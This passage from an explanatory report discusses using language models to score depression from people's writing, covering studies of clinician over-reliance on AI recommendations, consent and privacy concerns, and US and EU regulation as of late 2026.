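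A chatbot could respond by itself, but there is better evidence that models can recognise a good response than that they can give one. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025), McBain, Cantor and colleagues had three models from 2024 rate possible replies to 24 remarks by depressed or suicidal patients. All three rated the replies 0.6 to 0.9 points higher than suicide experts did on a seven-point scale. Even so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were closer to the experts' than were those of counsellors in an earlier study who had just had training on suicide. The models are now old, and McBain and colleagues point out that judging a reply is different from talking to someone at risk.

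### Whether explanations protect against wrong scores

Keeping a clinician in charge is the usual safeguard, and it depends on the clinician noticing when the score is wrong. Experiments with other kinds of decision support suggest that a written rationale, though intended to help, may not make clinicians better at noticing these errors.

The closest experiment in psychiatry is Jacobs and colleagues' *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021). They gave 220 clinicians written cases of depression and asked them to choose a treatment, sometimes with a computer's recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices. When a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately than they did on their own.

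Jabbour and colleagues found a similar problem in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), where 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. They were right 73% of the time without help. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when the predictions came with explanations. These explanations were highlighted areas of an X-ray, which are harder to interpret than a sentence about a patient's sleep.

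Neither experiment tested written reasons for symptom scores. These could work better, because a clinician can check a quotation against the text, or worse, because an accurate quotation makes a wrong score more convincing even if the quoted passage had no influence on the score. In Daniel's case, the quotations about his low mood would all be accurate, but they wouldn't prompt the doctor to ask about mania.

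A clinic can reduce this risk by having clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's. It can also insert known errors during training and measure how many the clinicians catch.

### Scoring people who have not asked

The volunteers in the eRisk collections agreed to let researchers use their posts, but most people whose posts a system could read have not. They may have written under a false name for a small forum. Scoring their posts for depression turns scattered remarks into health information that they never stated and may not know about themselves.

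Anyone can read public posts, but reading them with a program differs from reading them in person because a program can go through 500 posts by every member of a forum and give each member a score, which no human reader does. An employer, insurer or landlord could use that score against a person, who would have no chance to dispute it. Posts also contain information about other people, such as the exhausted sister in the earlier example, whose sibling can't consent for her.

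Consent for care should cover which texts the system will read and how far back it will go, because a patient may gladly let a therapist score a weekly diary but not ten years of social media posts. It should also cover which company's model will process the texts, who will see the score and what will happen if the score suggests danger. Patients also need a way to refuse without losing treatment.

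### The law in late 2026

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends on its intended use. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) uses "diagnostics" to include any device intended to help assess, evaluate or monitor a psychiatric patient, even if it doesn't make the diagnosis. A product sold to estimate patients' depression scores would probably count as a medical device, though the same code might not if it were used to study anonymous groups. Most mental-health apps are sold as wellness products, which the FDA has not reviewed.

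By November 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page by an app maker, counts 1,614 authorised devices on the September 2026 list, none of them a generative AI product for a mental-health condition.

The rules for such products are not yet settled. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). According to the law firm Knobbe, the FDA proposes rating risk by what the software does and by the consequences of relying on it when something is wrong. By early November, patients, providers and companies had submitted hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

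The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards (Crowell, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). For depression scores, such monitoring would have to include interviews with people the system did not flag, because clinicians will notice many false alarms but a missed case may never be noticed.

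In the European Union, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions generally needs an independent assessment under the Medical Device Regulation. The EU AI Act classes AI devices that need such an assessment as high-risk. These devices must be overseen by people who know about the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, though the Act's high-risk requirements will not apply to them before August 2027. The Act also bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools, but it defines emotion recognition as using biometric data, such as a face or voice, so the ban does not cover scoring an employee's written messages.

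Data protection law partly covers that gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or medical care. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the stricter rules for sensitive data also cover information that only indirectly reveals sensitive details, so an inferred depression score very probably counts as health data. Another exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but someone who posts complaints about sleep has not published a depression score.

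The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, but not to most companies that analyse social media. Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 expressly covers health information that a company infers from other data.

States have also begun to restrict AI in therapy. An Illinois law passed in August 2025 bars licensed therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions on its own or detect clients' emotions or mental states, and it requires them to review any treatment plan AI drafts. Read literally, the ban on detecting mental states could cover a model that fills in a depression questionnaire from a client's messages, even if the therapist checks every score. Nevada's 2025 law prohibits companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental healthcare, so it restricts the marketing of a scoring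 system more than its use in research.
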